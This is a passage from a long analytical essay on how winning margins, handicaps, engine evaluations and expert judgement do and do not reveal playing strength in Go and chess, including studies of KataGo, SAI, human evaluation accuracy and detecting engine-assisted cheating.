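Against the weaker network, the mild setting added ten points to the average margin without losing more games. Those points had been available under the ordinary goal too, but it didn't reward winning by more. This is the clearest evidence that the reward produces small margins. The strong setting won by 36 points on a board with only 81 intersections, but it lost about three times as many games. Against an equal opponent, even the mild setting seems to have won fewer games, though results varied so much among the three networks that the size of the drop is uncertain.

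When they played Black, however, the same networks won by 17.4 points on average with win rate as their only goal, and they won just as often. Maximising win rate therefore doesn't force a small margin. The margin depends on other things, such as how the opponent happens to lose.

### Handicaps as a measure of hidden strength

If the margin of victory is a poor measure of how much stronger the winner is, one can give the opponent points in advance and see when the engine stops winning. Morandin and colleagues tested the engine SAI this way in May 2019, in a match with Oh Chimin, a 7-dan Korean amateur. Oh's European rating was 2,752, just below Fan Hui's 2,771. SAI played with the usual goal of maximising its chance of winning. After each SAI win, its handicap rose by two points for the next game.

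SAI won the first game, on even terms, by 2.5 points, but that margin understated the difference in strength. SAI then won by resignation with a two-point handicap and again with a four-point handicap, though four points would have turned its first win into a 1.5-point loss. Oh won the fourth game, in which SAI gave six points. SAI won the fifth by 1.5 points with the same handicap and the colours reversed. Morandin and colleagues reviewed the first game and found signs that SAI had started giving up points at around move 20.

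With only five games, the limit could easily have come out lower. In the third game, Oh missed a winning sequence at move 30. In the fourth, Oh repeated the third game's opening up to move 15 and didn't miss the chance again. The team put the real difference at about four to six points, which seems fair and is well above 2.5 even at the low end.

The team's computer matches show that a winning margin can also exaggerate the difference in strength. As Black, the strong networks beat the weaker one by 17.4 points on average, yet a handicap of only six points made the games even. As White, they won by 7.5 points on average, and the handicap needed was about seven. A losing player has little reason to protect the score and may take risks that make the defeat larger. This would explain the gap between margin and handicap for Black, but the experiment didn't test it. The handicap that makes the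 games even is a better measure of strength than the winning margin.

### Rewarding points directly

Go programmers had long believed that rewarding an engine for its score, the obvious cure for slack moves, makes it play worse. Morandin and colleagues explained why it should in the first SAI paper. The search averages the values of many positions, so if those values are scores, a small chance of an enormous win can outweigh a large chance of a narrow one. Suppose one line wins by half a point for certain, while another wins by 40 points a fifth of the time and otherwise loses by 5. The second line averages +4 points, so an engine that maximises score chooses it and loses four games out of five.

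In *Leela Zero Score*, Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tested this belief by training a 9 by 9 version of Leela Zero to predict and maximise the final score difference. They followed much the same training procedure as for SAI. The engine learned to play sensibly but stopped improving early, about 1,500 Elo points below SAI. The Elo formula implies that it would beat SAI less than once in 5,000 games, but this is an extrapolation. In actual games, the engine scored 48% against a version of SAI rated about 3000 and 15.5% against one rated about 3500.

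The engine also lost 14–1 to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors. It had a clear advantage in several of those games. Metta found that it wouldn't sacrifice a few stones for a better result elsewhere. In balanced positions where a narrow win was available, it repeatedly tried to increase its score, overreached and lost. The averaging argument predicts this behaviour. But Pasqualini and colleagues trained only one such engine, and it may be partly weak because score is harder to learn from, rather than because it overreaches during play.

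SAI's experiments support the same conclusion without that complication, since the networks had already learned from wins and losses. At the most extreme setting, the search treated every position as even, so it played for as many points as possible. With this setting, SAI's share of wins as Black against an ordinary copy of itself fell from 30% to 0.5%.

KataGo, which Wu released in 2019, keeps the reward for winning and adds a smaller one for points. If *x* is the final score difference, the search maximises the average of

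sign(*x*) + *c* × (2/π) × arctan((*x* − *x*₀) / *b*)

The first part is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second part, *b* is the width of the board (19 on a full-sized one), and *c* sets how much the score counts. Wu started training with *c* at 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days. The arctangent rises steeply near its centre and flattens on both sides, so the score part always stays between −*c* and +*c*.

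At the start of each search, KataGo resets the centre of the curve, *x*₀, to the network's current predicted score. If *x*₀ stayed at zero, an engine 40 points ahead would be far out on the flat part, and an extra point would count for less than a fifth of what it counts in an even game. With re-centring, the next point gained or lost always falls on the steep part, whether KataGo is 40 points ahead or 40 behind. Wu said he added the score term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing handicap games. An engine that maximises only its chance of winning plays handicap games badly when it starts far behind, because it estimates almost the same very low chance of winning for every move.

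The first part of the formula runs from −1 to +1, so one percentage point of win rate adds 0.02. With *c* at 0.4, one point of score near the centre adds about 0.013. KataGo will therefore give up at most about two-thirds of a percentage point of win rate to gain a point. Larger gains add less per point, so 50 extra points count for only about two and a half times as much as 10.

This is enough to reverse the choice between the safe and greedy lines. Suppose *x*₀ is 5, midway between their expected leads, and we ignore the spread around each lead, which makes little difference here. The safe line, with its 98.9% win rate, then totals about 0.93, and the greedy line about 0.98. KataGo would take the extra seven points at slightly greater risk. It would still reject the gamble for a 40-point win, because losing four games out of five lowers the total by far more than the score part can raise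 it.

The American Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in an August 2026 interview in *go lives* that "KataGo is no longer slack". That is broadly right, but given this trade-off between points and win rate, KataGo should still give up a point whenever that raises its win rate by a full percentage point. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, goes too far when it describes KataGo as trying to win by the largest possible margin. The engine in Pasqualini and colleagues' experiment did try to maximise its margin, and it played much worse.

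Although score makes a poor goal on its own, it also gave KataGo useful information during training. The network learns to predict the final score and who will own each intersection, as well as who will win. A loss alone doesn't show which part of the board the network misjudged, but the ownership of each intersection does. When Wu removed these extra predictions, the network needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength.

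### Lead and win rate on the same screen

Spectators in 2016 saw neither a win rate nor an expected lead. Anyone can now run KataGo, which reports both. Morse says some Go broadcasts now show KataGo's win rate as a black and white bar, with the lead in points beside it. Whether a broadcast uses one depends on the audience and the broadcaster's taste. vazquez nunez, a Go player writing in 2026, says such bars give viewers of a commentary stream context.

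Either the win rate or the lead in points can mislead a viewer who sees only one of them. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe a game in which Black starts with a large handicap and gradually loses it. The win rate stays above 90% for a long time, then collapses when the lead disappears. A viewer who sees only the win rate will look for something special in the last small mistake, though it was one of many. The lead in points would have shown the decline from the start. But a viewer who sees only the points may mistake a 1.5-point lead late in the game for a position that either side could win.

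One example is a match in Seoul in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in the world, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, meaning that Black begins with two stones on the board and White then moves. Shin started the third game with an 18.5-point lead and a 99% win rate, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Other estimates of the handicap are similar, at about 17 points in 羊城晚报's report on the second game, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and 19.5 on the teaching site Nordic Go Dojo.

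In SAI's formula, an 18.5-point lead and a 99% win rate give a β of about 0.25, close to the invented value for an early position. KataGo doesn't use this formula, so the agreement is only a rough check, but the formula gives an idea of how the win rate falls as such a lead shrinks. At the same β, a 13-point lead would mean a win rate of 96%, and a 6.5-point lead 84%. Losing the first 5.5 points would lower Shin's win rate by less than three percentage points, losing the next 6.5 by about 13, and losing the last 6.5 by about 33. Because β actually rises as the board fills up, the win rate would stay high for longer and then fall faster.

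Shin lost the first game. According to 羊城晚报, KataGo wore down his lead during the opening without any clear error on his part, then immediately punished a small mistake at move 90. Hong Min-pyo, the Korean national team's head coach, was commentating and said at that point that winning was almost impossible. Whether he was relying on a display or on the board, he reached that verdict well before the end, which the commentators did not manage in the close games of 2016. Shin then won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

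Shin's results provide the same kind of measurement as SAI's handicap games. Starting about 18.5 points behind, KataGo recovered roughly 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. In an even game, it would probably have won by an uninformative margin. Morse thought the third result extraordinary. FineArt, another leading engine, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap, and most of its losses are by no more than a few points.

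However, the match conditions favoured Shin, who had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Morse also believes that the organisers left KataGo's handicap settings off. Shin told reporters after the first game that he had never won a practice game at two stones. Two wins under these conditions suggest a smaller gap than most people had assumed, but they don't show how large it is.

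Shin was also playing slack moves. Morse says that Shin deliberately let the lead shrink in the third game to simplify the position, so Shin chose to give up some of the seven points that KataGo recovered. Commentators had found it strange when AlphaGo gave up points for certainty in the same way. Viewers in 2026 could follow Shin's choice more easily because they could see the size of the lead and knew it was more than Shin needed.

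The players have no such display. Morse would use an engine's win rate during a game if that were possible, but neither Morse nor Shin can work one out unaided. They have to judge who is more likely to win from a count of up to about 60 points for each side and their intuition about the unsettled areas.

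## How well experts judge a position and a player's strength

In *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023), 63 players looked at a position for five seconds and then judged which side stood better and by how much. The weakest were candidate masters, rated a little above 2000 Elo. Eight players were rated above 2700, including one above 2800, at a time when only 39 people in the world were above 2700.

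### Five seconds per position

Each player judged 56 positions, taken from recent games between professionals rated about 2600. After five seconds the board disappeared and the player chose one of the seven verdicts that chess books use: equal, or a small, clear or decisive advantage for White or Black. The engine Fritz 12 supplied the reference answers. Chassy and colleagues numbered the verdicts from −3 to +3 and counted how many steps each answer was from Fritz's.

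| Group | Elo rating | Players | Average error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 2000–2199 | 14 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 2200–2399 | 15 | 1.52 |
| International players | 2400–2599 | 17 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 2600 and above | 17 | 1.17 |

There were eight positions at each of the seven levels, so someone who answered "equal" every time would have been off by 12/7, or 1.71 steps, on average. The candidate masters did only slightly better, and the world-class players did better by about half a step. This comparison is a little unfair to the players, who could presumably tell something about which side was better, while always answering "equal" gives no information about that. Still, an average error of more than one step means that some of the best players in the world would often call a small advantage equal, or a clear advantage small.

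Chassy and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the players' results:

average error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × Elo

By this line, error falls by about 0.07 of a step for every 100 rating points. It would reach zero at a rating of 4366, about 1,500 points above the best human, though the trend may not stay linear that far. Rating accounted for 44% of the variance in players' average error, which doesn't mean that it can predict 44% of the mistakes in individual positions. Some of the remaining variance is luck, since each average comes from only 56 answers.

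Players were less accurate in crowded positions. The average error was 1.31 steps in positions with about 16 pieces and 1.50 in those with about 25. Chassy and colleagues explain this with a theory that experts build a judgement from small, familiar patterns. More pieces mean more patterns to recognise and fit together, and five seconds may not be enough to do this.

### Why large advantages produced larger errors

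Accuracy also fell as the true advantage grew. Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts know less about lopsided positions because players usually resign before reaching them or soon afterwards. They also acknowledge that they had few positions at each level. But the scale could produce the same result even if players knew lopsided positions as well as any others, as an example with three imaginary players shows.

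| True advantage | Error of a player who answers at random | Error of a player who always says "equal" | Error of a player who sees half the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Small | 1.86 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Clear | 2.29 | 2 | 1 |
| Decisive | 3.00 | 3 | 1.5 |

The worst possible answer is three steps off in an equal position and six steps off when White has a decisive advantage. So a player who guesses some of the time will make larger errors at the ends of the scale than in the middle.

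Caution has a similar effect. An unsure player who wants to be as accurate as possible should answer near the middle of the scale, because that limits how wrong the answer can be. This works very well in equal positions and badly in decisive ones. The scale makes decisive positions easier to judge only for players who see the position fairly clearly, since no answer can overshoot "decisive".

Chassy and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so their results can't show how much of the pattern comes from caution. If much of it does, the players were doing what the commentators in Seoul mostly did, which was to call the game close because they couldn't tell who was ahead. The commentators' error grew as AlphaGo's lead did.

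### More time to look

Commentators have hours to follow a game, while players in the 2023 experiment had five seconds per position. Chassy and colleagues describe two older experiments that allowed more time. Holding (1979) gave players three minutes per position, and Charness (1981) gave them ten seconds for endgame positions. Stronger players evaluated positions better in both, but the best players in either experiment were rated between 1800 and 2000, below the weakest in the 2023 experiment. None of the three experiments shows how well grandmasters evaluate positions when they have time.

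Extra time probably helps. Moxley and colleagues (2012) let players think for five minutes and found that in complex positions they improved on the first move they had thought of. But choosing a move is a different task from judging who is ahead. Chassy and colleagues note that a player can sometimes find the right move by looking at only part of the board, while an evaluation has to take in all of it. Chess manuals list factors to compare, such as king safety, material, mobility, pawn structure and space, but rarely give a method for combining them, so a player may see correctly that White has more space and a weaker king and still not know who is better.

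This difference between the tasks may explain why the commentators on game 5 in Seoul judged single moves better than they judged who was ahead.

### Positions that a stronger player has chosen

The positions in the 2023 experiment came from games between evenly matched people, with average ratings of 2596 for White and 2607 for Black. Holding and Charness ran their experiments before any engine could outplay a grandmaster. So none of this work tests how well experts judge positions that a much stronger player has steered the game into, and there are reasons to expect them to do worse on those.

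An observer whose errors balance out over a random sample of positions will still tend to underrate a stronger player, because that player doesn't choose positions at random. Suppose three continuations in a Go game look equally good to a commentator, whose estimates are typically off by about 3 points, too high as often as too low. An engine that knew the true values would pick the best of the three, and the resulting position would on average be about 2.5 points better for the engine than the commentator thought. (This assumes the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The largest of three such errors averages 0.85 standard deviations.)

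Real engines only estimate the true values, so they would gain less than this from each choice. But they make a choice every turn, and small gains can add up before the territory is settled enough for people to count it. Redmond's account of game 2 in Seoul fits this pattern.

The weaker player's choices add to the problem. Lee would have headed for positions he thought were good for him, including some he overrated. A commentator who had studied the same openings and games would tend to overrate those positions too.

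Unfamiliar positions may also mislead experts. If experts judge by recognising patterns, as Chassy and colleagues argue, they should be less accurate when an engine creates arrangements that rarely occur in human games. An experiment could test these ideas by showing professionals two sets of positions with the same engine evaluations, one from games between people and one from games that a person lost to an engine. If the ideas are right, the professionals would make larger errors on the second set and would tend to overrate the human's position.

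### Estimating AlphaGo's strength from the Fan Hui games

Practical chances also depend on the strength of the players. Before the match in Seoul, the main public evidence of AlphaGo's strength was that it had won all five of its formal games against Fan Hui in London in October 2015.

Toby Manning of the British Go Association refereed AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui. He writes in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* that AlphaGo won a quiet first game by 1.5 points after a tight endgame, and that its style is "not very aggressive as long as it's not behind". In another game, AlphaGo gave away a very large corner without getting enough in return, and Manning called one of its moves "particularly crass". But Fan overplayed a few moves later and lost, and he was so upset that he went for a walk to compose himself. He resigned the last game when he was more than 20 points behind.

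Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who commented on the first four games for Manning's report, thought AlphaGo seemed stronger than Fan "but I couldn't tell by how much". Lee doubted it could challenge the world's best players, but said "maybe it becomes stronger when it faces a stronger opponent".

The results alone couldn't show how much stronger AlphaGo was. If the better player's chance of winning each game is *p*, the chance of winning all five is *p*⁵. The table uses the Elo formula to show how likely a 5–0 score is for different gaps in strength.

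| Rating advantage over Fan | Chance of winning each game | Chance of winning all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 200 | 76% | 25% |
| 400 | 91% | 62% |
| 800 | 99% | 95% |

The 5–0 score is good evidence that AlphaGo was stronger than Fan, but it sets almost no upper limit on how much stronger. It fits a 400-point rating gap about as well as an 800-point one.

So the professionals had to rely on the moves, and some of those were poor evidence of strength. An engine that maximises its chance of winning can be expected to play calmly when it is not behind and to win by margins as small as 1.5 points, whether it is slightly or vastly stronger than its opponent. The two amateurs who assessed Leela Zero's games on the small board found more fault with its play than with SAI's, although Leela Zero had won every game. The lost corner is better evidence of weakness because, by Manning's account,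 AlphaGo was in a bad position there and had no lead to give away.

### Predictions for the Seoul match

Most experts expected AlphaGo to lose. According to the AFP report *Computer draws first blood in clash with Go grandmaster* (2016), Lee Sedol predicted that he would win clearly, saying that AlphaGo's play against Fan had been nowhere near good enough to beat him. During the match, Lynn, a Korean studies specialist at the University of British Columbia, recorded that Ke Jie, the Chinese professional then ranked first in the world, had predicted that Lee would win 5–0 or 4–1.

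Forecasts in January had been more varied. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Jonathan Schaeffer, who designed the program that solved draughts, said he would bet on the human. Hajin Lee gave each side a 50% chance, a more favourable view of AlphaGo than the verdict in Manning's report. Lee attributed this view to having heard more about the program and been amazed by its strength, so information from outside the games seems to have changed Lee's mind.

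AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1. One match can't refute a forecast of 50%, but this result counts heavily against Ke's. If Lee had an 80% chance of winning each game, a 4–1 win for him would be typical, and he would lose four or more of the five games less than once in a hundred matches.

These forecasts combined an estimate of AlphaGo's strength in October with a guess about how much it would improve by March. Lee Sedol's remark was about the October version, which he never played, so the result in Seoul can't show whether he misread its games with Fan. He may have judged those games correctly and then wrongly assumed that he would face much the same opponent.

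He had some warning, as AFP reports that AlphaGo's makers said before the match that it had grown stronger since the games with Fan. AFP doesn't say by how much, and a player studying the October games couldn't work it out. Games from five months earlier are normally a fair guide to human professionals, who don't usually improve enormously in that time, but a poor guide to an engine that can play itself day and night.

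Schaeffer thought AlphaGo might improve enough to reach the top "within a year or two". He compared it to the chess computer Deep Blue, which by his account began regularly beating grandmasters in 1989 and beat the world champion eight years later. He mainly misjudged how fast AlphaGo would improve, and the games against Fan contained little information about that.

After AlphaGo had won two games against Lee, Ke gave himself a 60–70% chance against it, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 70 to 150 points. Lynn notes that Ke had beaten Lee in eight of their ten games, the expected score for a lead of about 240 points. So Ke was in effect rating AlphaGo roughly 90 to 170 points above Lee, though days earlier he had expected it to lose nearly every game. A player that far above Lee would win the first two games about half the time. Ke's new estimate therefore fit the results well, but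 an AlphaGo much stronger than Ke would have fit them even better.

### Telling an engine from a person

The observers in Seoul knew which player was the engine. Observers who don't know have to notice from the moves that one player is far above human strength. The games with Fan suggested that this could be hard. Manning told *Nature*, in comments reprinted in *Scientific American*, that "you couldn't tell who was the human and who was the computer". The exceptions were that AlphaGo moved faster than Fan and perhaps played more calmly than a person would. Fan said that if nobody had told him, he might have taken AlphaGo for a slightly strange but very strong person.

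Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, tested this at Delft University of Technology. Each of 24 players played eight five-minute games, two against each of four hidden opponents. One opponent was a person rated 1136 on the chess site Lichess. Another was Maia, an engine trained to predict human moves, in a version that imitates players rated about 1100. The other two were Stockfish at a low setting and at full strength. The experimenter entered every reply after ten seconds so that players couldn't identify the engines by their speed. After each game, the player said whether the opponent had been a human or an engine.

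| Opponent | Judged an engine | Judged a human |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 of 48 games | 34 |
| Maia | 15 | 33 |
| Weakened Stockfish | 30 | 18 |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 36 | 12 |

The players gave almost identical verdicts on Maia and the person. Of the 192 verdicts, 115 were right, or 60%. Three of the four opponents were engines, so answering "engine" every time would have scored 75%, but the players didn't know the proportion. In a quarter of the games against full-strength Stockfish, the player thought the opponent was a person.

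The players may have recognised strength more than style. Their average rating was 1564, so they mostly beat the human and Maia and lost to full-strength Stockfish. Someone who called strong opponents engines and weak ones human would have got similar results. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using opponents of equal strength.

The reasons players gave for their verdicts weren't much help either. Some took mistakes as a sign of a human, and others took them as a sign of a weakened engine. Players used words such as "strange" and "weird" most often about the weakened Stockfish, which mixes very strong moves with deliberate errors that don't look human.

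Higher-rated players tended to be better at spotting full-strength Stockfish and worse at spotting Maia, an engine trained to play like a person. With only 24 players, neither tendency was statistically reliable. Eisma and colleagues suggest that stronger players are better at recognising humanlike moves but don't realise that an engine can make them too.

### Games with hidden engine help

Cheating makes the problem harder because a cheat may use an engine for only a few moves. In *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, von Hippel describes two experiments he ran with David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland.

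The researchers began with an online tournament in which eight players, rated roughly 1700 to 2300, played each other twice. Before each round, the researchers secretly told some players that they would be cheating. During the game, they sent those players Stockfish's best moves at moments they judged critical. The players could ignore the suggestions, and some did to avoid suspicion. After the tournament, everyone could accuse any of their opponents. Players gained a point for a correct accusation and lost a point for a false one. A cheat who was caught lost a point and a half. Prize money depended on each player's total score.

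PedroPinhata's *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals* summarises the results that Smerdon gave on a podcast. Players' accusations of cheating were correct 69% of the time. Smerdon compared this with 50% for chance, which is the right comparison only if about half the possible accusations would have been true. The 69% also covers only cases in which players were suspicious enough to risk a point, and it doesn't count the cheats whom nobody accused.

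The best predictor of an accusation was how many blunders the accuser had made. Neither the number of engine moves the opponent had played nor the rating gap made a difference. Smerdon suspects that players were partly looking for someone else to blame. They may instead have judged the opponent's strength by the result, since a player who blunders loses badly and the winner then looks very strong.

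For the second experiment, von Hippel and Smerdon turned the tournament into an online survey. They used 72 cases, each one player's side of a game, with a balance of cheating and honest play. Each participant saw seven cases, along with the players' approximate ratings, a graph of the engine's evaluation through the game, and the time spent on each move. According to PedroPinhata, participants could also check the games with their own engines. For each case, they said whether the player had cheated and how confident they were.

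More than 10,000 people had tried the survey when von Hippel wrote about it. PedroPinhata's figures come from over 4,000 whose ratings the researchers could verify. They averaged 3.8 correct answers out of seven, or about 54%, where guessing would give 3.5. Stronger players did somewhat better, but years of experience made more difference. Even people who had played for more than ten years were right only 58% of the time. Fabiano Caruana, one of the best players in the world, got three out of seven.

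These results are preliminary. Chessable, the chess-training company that supported the research, later gave the number of participants as 6,769 and said the analysis was still under way. But the leaderboard von Hippel published, which lists 45 people with perfect scores, is consistent with the results. Guessing gets all seven right once in 128 attempts on average, which would produce about 78 perfect scores among 10,000 people or 53 among 6,769. The comparison is rough because some participants probably didn't finish, but it gives no sign of a sizeable group of experts who can reliably spot engine help.

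The participants could see from an engine's evaluation who was ahead. Their difficulty was in deciding whether a player of a given rating could have found the moves without help. A strong move looks the same whether it came from a person or an engine, and a single game contains only a few moves that would help tell the two apart.

Smerdon said that some very strong players greatly overestimated their ability to detect cheating. Experience may not correct this overconfidence. A study by Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), which appears in the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, found that tournament players stay overconfident about their own playing strength despite years of precise public ratings. Players get far less feedback on their suspicions, since they seldom learn for certain whether an opponent cheated.

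### What makes observers suspicious

In *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)*, Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez interviewed 24 Spanish players rated between 2100 and 2500 after short online matches. Some had played unaided, some had used an engine throughout, and some could ask for its help three times. Players became suspicious when an opponent made awkward or incomprehensible moves, played at an uneven level or used time erratically. These are signs of unexpected behaviour, and an engine user who plays natural-looking moves at a steady pace will avoid most of them.

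Players' suspicions depended at least as much on what they assumed about the experiment before the game began. Only one of the unaided players suspected an opponent of using an engine. The others assumed that everyone else was also playing without one. Players who had an engine assumed that their opponents had one too, so they were more suspicious, even of opponents who had no help. The study is small and its findings are preliminary.

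Cheating was about as common as honest play in the survey, but it is much rarer in real chess. In *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, Regan (2024) puts the rate at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 200 for online chess, and between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 10,000 for games played in person. Suppose 1 online opponent in 100 is cheating, and an experienced player judges both cheats and honest players correctly 58% of the time. Over 10,000 games, that player would correctly suspect about 58 cheats and wrongly suspect about 4,158 honest players, so only about 1.4% of the suspicions would be correct.

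Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, uses statistics to detect cheating, comparing a player's moves with those expected at the player's rating. An honest player will get a score of 3.54 standard deviations about once in 5,000 performances. If only one player in 5,000 cheats, honest players will produce about as many such scores as cheats do, even if every cheat produces one, so the score alone would not be enough to show that a player cheated. Regan notes that the International Chess Federation accepts a much lower score, 2.5, when there is also physical evidence from the playing hall.

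Light cheating is hard for statistical methods to detect, too. *Chess Signatures of Play* (2026) simulated a player who consults an engine only in the most complex positions. When the engine supplied half the moves, the detector gave a randomly chosen assisted game a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one 78% of the time, where chance would be 50%. It did worse with fewer assisted moves. It did much better when it combined the evidence from a whole match, almost always catching a player who used the engine for a third of the moves, but it usually missed one who used it for only a handful in each game.

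## Why an even evaluation does not mean even chances

An engine evaluation that a spectator looks up may be correct and still be a poor guide to who will win, because it describes a game between equally strong players. When one player is stronger, that player can be the favourite in an even position, and sometimes in a bad one.

### Turning centipawns into chances

Lichess converts Stockfish's evaluation into a percentage with a formula that simplifies to

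Win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × *c*))

where *c* is the evaluation in centipawns. Lichess describes the result as the chance of winning, but it is 50% at 0.00, where many games end in draws, so it can only be an expected score. Lichess based the curve on games among players rated 2300 on its site. According to the blog post *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy*, these were rapid games.

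Stockfish's developers model wins and losses separately and count the rest as draws. With *x* as the evaluation in pawns, and for a position with about three quarters of the pieces' total value still on the board, their curves are roughly

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp((1 − *x*) / 0.2))

chance of losing = 1 / (1 + exp((1 + *x*) / 0.2))

Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) records the fit behind these numbers. The developers based it on about two million games between recent Stockfish versions of almost exactly equal strength. The table compares the two conversions.

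| Evaluation | Stockfish wins against itself | Stockfish's expected score against itself | Expected score on the Lichess curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 7.6% | 54% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 75% | 59% |
| +2.00 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 68% |
| +3.00 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 75% |

A two-pawn advantage practically decides a game between two copies of Stockfish, while a 2300-rated Lichess player with the same advantage scores only about two-thirds of the possible points. Part of this difference comes from the unit in which Stockfish displays its evaluation. In the September 2026 update, Stockfish's developers rescaled the display, so a position formerly shown as +0.78 now appears as about +1.00. If Lichess keeps its formula, the winning chances it displays for the same position and players will rise from 57% to 59%.

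Most of the contrast must come from who was playing, though. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, another blog post, argues that the Lichess curve underestimates how often grandmasters win from a good position in slow games. Separate curves for grandmasters, club players or blitz would each be right for their own group. But Lichess and Stockfish both fitted their curves to games between players of about the same strength, and neither formula has a term for a difference in strength between the players.

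### A position rated 0.00 with 400 points between the players

Suppose White is rated 2400, Black is rated 2000, and Stockfish evaluates the position as 0.00 after ten moves. Stockfish's curve gives a 98.7% chance of a draw. The Lichess curve gives each side an expected score of 50%, but the Elo formula gives White 91%.

All three can be right because each is about a different pair of players. In this game, White will make fewer and smaller mistakes over the next forty moves. An observer who correctly values the position at 0.00 but takes that to mean even chances is off by 41 percentage points.

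The 0.91 is also approximate, because the Elo formula applies to whole games and ignores who has White. The figure is reasonable after ten moves, when nearly all the difficult decisions are still to come, but it would be far too high in a simple ending that a 2000-rated player can hold without much thought.

How good a position would Black need to make the chances equal? Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, analysed 10,317 tournament games from 2010 to 2012 with four engines. Using the Stockfish of the time, they found that a player's results rose with the evaluation along a curve close to 1 / (1 + exp(−0.0078*c*)). The Elo formula has the same shape, with 0.00576 per rating point in place of 0.0078 per centipawn. A rough way to combine them is to add the two terms:

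expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.0078*c* − 0.00576*d*))

where *d* is the player's rating advantage. By this formula a 150-point advantage makes up for being 111 centipawns behind. Regan and colleagues found much the same directly from the games, where 150 rating points offset a little over 1.00 on Stockfish's scale. (It was 0.60 to 0.70 on the other engines, because that version of Stockfish gave values about 1.5 times as high.)

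For a 400-point rating gap, the formula gives 295 centipawns, or about two pawns on the other engines' scale. Regan and colleagues did not closely examine gaps this large, so the figure is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. It suggests that Black could be two or three pawns ahead and still have no better than an even chance.

### Telling an engine who is playing

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. Since 2023, users have been able to enter the players' ratings to adjust its forecast of wins, draws and losses. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes two adjustments. The overall rating level sets how accurately both sides are expected to play, so lower ratings reduce the forecast chance of a draw. The rating difference, a setting called Contempt, then moves the forecast towards the stronger player.

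The blog post *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* adjusts Leela's estimates for player ratings in a single game. Entering a rating of 2800 lowered the estimated chance of a draw throughout. Then setting Black's rating to 2800 and White's to 2700 raised Black's estimated winning chances and lowered White's, although the moves were the same and the graph kept its general shape.

An evaluation adjusted for the players' rating is much closer to what a spectator wants to know, but the adjustment is incomplete. Leela's developers point out that the search keeps its full strength and still finds tactics that players of the stated rating would miss. If Black's only defence is a move that no 2000-rated player would find, the search may still find it and count the position as defended.

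### Even positions that favour one side

An engine evaluation of zero doesn't necessarily mean equal chances, even between players with equal ratings. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) studied 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 evaluates within a tenth of a pawn of zero. Lichess players reached these positions 16.1 million times in Park's sample of October 2025 games, about three quarters of them in blitz.

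For every game, Park calculated the score White should expect given both players' ratings and the time control. A position's skew is the average difference between White's actual and expected scores. The typical skew was about two percentage points, favouring White in some positions and Black in others.

Two points could easily be noise, so Park randomly divided the players' accounts into two groups and measured each position separately in both, with no account contributing to both measurements. Park then compared positions only with others from the same opening, which removes the effect of an opening that generally suits one side. The replication slope was 0.69, where 1 would mean that a skew in one group fully carried over to the other and 0 would mean no relation. Random error lowers this slope, and among the 150 most frequently played positions it was 0.94. Games from June 2026 showed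 the same pattern, with a slope of 0.90 between the two months.

After adjusting for time control and move number, Park also found that in the positions with the largest repeatable skews, the disfavoured players spent about two thirds more time on their next move than the favoured players did.

These skews are real, but most are small compared with the effect of a difference in strength. Park equates five percentage points with a gap of about 50 rating points, so the typical skew is equivalent to less than 20 rating points. The skew reached five percentage points in both groups in only 71 of the positions, and four reached ten. The larger skews occur in sharp gambits, but also in some quiet positions without an obvious trap.

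Park's data can't show that the positions cause the skews, because players choose their openings. Someone who has studied a line tends to reach it often, play it quickly and score well against an opponent who is seeing it for the first time. Dividing the accounts into two groups doesn't solve this, since each group will contain both prepared and unprepared players. The favoured players moved faster than players in neutral positions, but preparation would explain this equally well as one side having the harder task. Separating the two explanations would require assigning players to positions and sides at random, which Park plans to do in a companion study.

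### Where people go wrong

A position can also be hard for both players. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how hard it would be to follow an engine's best line for eight half-moves, four by each side. At each step the calculation uses the gap between the engine's best and second-best moves. The chance of choosing the best one is

1 / (1 + exp(−gap / Δ₀))

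where Δ₀ is 10 centipawns for an expert and 100 for a beginner. With a gap of 50 centipawns, the expert chooses correctly 99% of the time and the beginner 62%. Barthelemy combined the chances for the whole line into a single measure of difficulty.

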